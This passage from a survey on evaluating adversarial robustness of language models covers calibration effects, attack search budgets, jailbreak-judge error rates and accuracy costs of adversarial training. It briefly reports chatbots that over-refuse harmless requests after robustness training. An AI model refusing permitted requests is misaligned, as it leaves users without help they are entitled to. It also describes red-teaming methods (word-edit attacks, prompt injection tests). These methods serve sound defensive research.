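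Attacks can also fail against a model whose predictions all have very low confidence. When the predicted probabilities were barely above 50%, accuracy under DeepWordBug rose from 20.1% to 32.2%, and standard calibration hardly changed this. Raina and colleagues then chose the temperature at which an attack on validation data lowered accuracy the most, and accuracy fell to 22.0%. Reusing texts that had fooled the ordinary model was not an adequate substitute for calibration, since the DDi model still scored 52.5% on such texts from TextFooler, compared with 18.4% after calibration.

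Wang and Lin ran both attacks with default settings and do not describe calibrating the models first, which could have inflated their results. In their tests of DeBERTa on a collection of short film reviews, high-temperature training raised accuracy under TextFooler from 9.9% to 47.8%. In calibrated tests by Raina and colleagues on the same collection, accuracy rose from 18.8% to 26.8%. The two groups used different temperatures and training settings, so comparing their results doesn't directly measure how much of the apparent gain is illusory, but the real benefit is probably much smaller than the gain reported in the benchmark.

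Some of the benefit remained in the calibrated tests, where a high training temperature also improved PGD, FreeLB and ASCC under all four attacks, by 1 to 12 points. On a dataset of tweets labelled by emotion, the gains were mostly below 2 points.

### Search budgets and judges

When an attack's search has a fixed limit, a model that only takes longer to break can look robust. Suppose one model fails after 60 edits and another after 160. With a limit of 100 edits, the attack success rates are 100% and 0%, but with a limit of 200, both are 100%. Tamber and colleagues saw this effect when they attacked a retriever with random edits. Adversarial training seemed to lower the success rate much more when the attack could try about 8,000 candidates than when it could try about 131,000.

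A large edit budget is fair only if the edits leave the correct answer unchanged. Hundreds of random edits to a passage about trees leave it irrelevant to a question about caffeine, so the retriever should still rank it low. But the same number of edits could turn a positive film review into a negative one, which would change the correct label. Even for the scoring models, Tamber and colleagues suspect that many successful language-model swaps were reasonable edits for which a slightly higher score is not a real error.

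For chatbots, the measured success rate also depends on the judge. If the true rate is s, and the judge misses a share m of harmful replies and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones, the measured rate is

s(1 − m) + (1 − s)f

If a judge misses 30% of harmful replies (m) and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones (f), a true attack success rate of 80% is measured as 57%, and a true rate of 0% is measured as 5%. Missed harm makes a weak model look more robust than it is, while false alarms make a strong model look less robust. False alarms also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in a thousand, and one flagged reply in 800 attempts counts as a success for the attack, a model that never produces a harmful reply is still counted as failing on about 55% of requests.

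An adequate evaluation therefore includes:

- a definition of U(x), and separate results for attacks inside and outside the set used in training,
- attacks with and without gradients, run on a calibrated copy of the model where they use its probabilities,
- results at several budgets, up to the point where more search no longer helps,
- the share of inputs that withstand every attack, as well as the result for each attack,
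- a check by people of a sample of altered texts and of the judge's decisions, and
- performance on ordinary inputs, including harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

The combined figure can show a serious weakness that an average hides. The L-infinity model on CIFAR-10 averaged 41.3% over the three kinds of attack but withstood all of them on only 15.6% of images. Separate figures for each attack are also useful, because a lead in the combined figure can come from one familiar attack, as DAT's did with inpainting. Attacks that search differently from the training method, such as PISmith in the tests of SecPO, are the most informative about transfer.

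### The cost in ordinary performance

Training with interval bounds and training with Charmer both lowered ordinary accuracy by several points, and several chatbots began to refuse harmless requests. But Tamber and colleagues report little or no loss. Combined training slightly improved ranking by the retriever and the reranker, and lowered the reward model's agreement with human preferences from 63.3% to 62.9%.

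Part of this difference comes from how the researchers chose the strength of training. For each method, they aimed for the strength that gave the lowest ordinary loss on held-out data, and even the "high" setting had to have a lower loss than ordinary training. This ruled out strengths that would noticeably harm ordinary performance. The gains in robustness were also limited, since most editing attacks still succeeded eventually. The experiments show that a model can gain some robustness without losing ordinary performance, but they don't show that the same is true of strong robustness.

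The training requirement also conflicts less with the task. A damaged text only has to score no higher than the original, and an accurate scorer would almost always satisfy this because random typos and unrelated sentences rarely improve a passage. SecPO's requirement is similarly compatible with good performance, since its target is the model's own answer without the injection.

Label invariance can conflict with the task if U(x) contains texts whose correct label differs from that of x. Suppose the data consist of equal numbers of "the film is now good" and "the film is not good", and the adversary may change one letter. Each text is then in the other's uncertainty set. A classifier that labels both correctly has no ordinary error but 100% robust error, because the adversary can always switch to the other text. A classifier that calls everything positive has 50% error on both measures.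 Adversarial training therefore favours the classifier that calls everything positive, and does so more consistently when the search for adversarial edits is stronger.

Loose bounds, like changed labels, can lower accuracy, and image classifiers lose accuracy even at radii where people see no difference. High-temperature training, which has no adversary, also lowered ordinary accuracy by 1 to 4 points in tests by Raina and colleagues. At the most robust temperature, though, the drop was at most 1 point on every dataset except the tweets.

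Over-refusal in chatbots can come from a similar error in the training data. If a rewriting model turns a harmful request into a harmless one, but the training target is still a refusal, the chatbot learns to refuse a harmless prompt. It may also refuse too much because its training included few harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Over-refusal does not always rise with robustness. On Zephyr-7B, MixAT was more robust than CAT but refused fewer harmless prompts.
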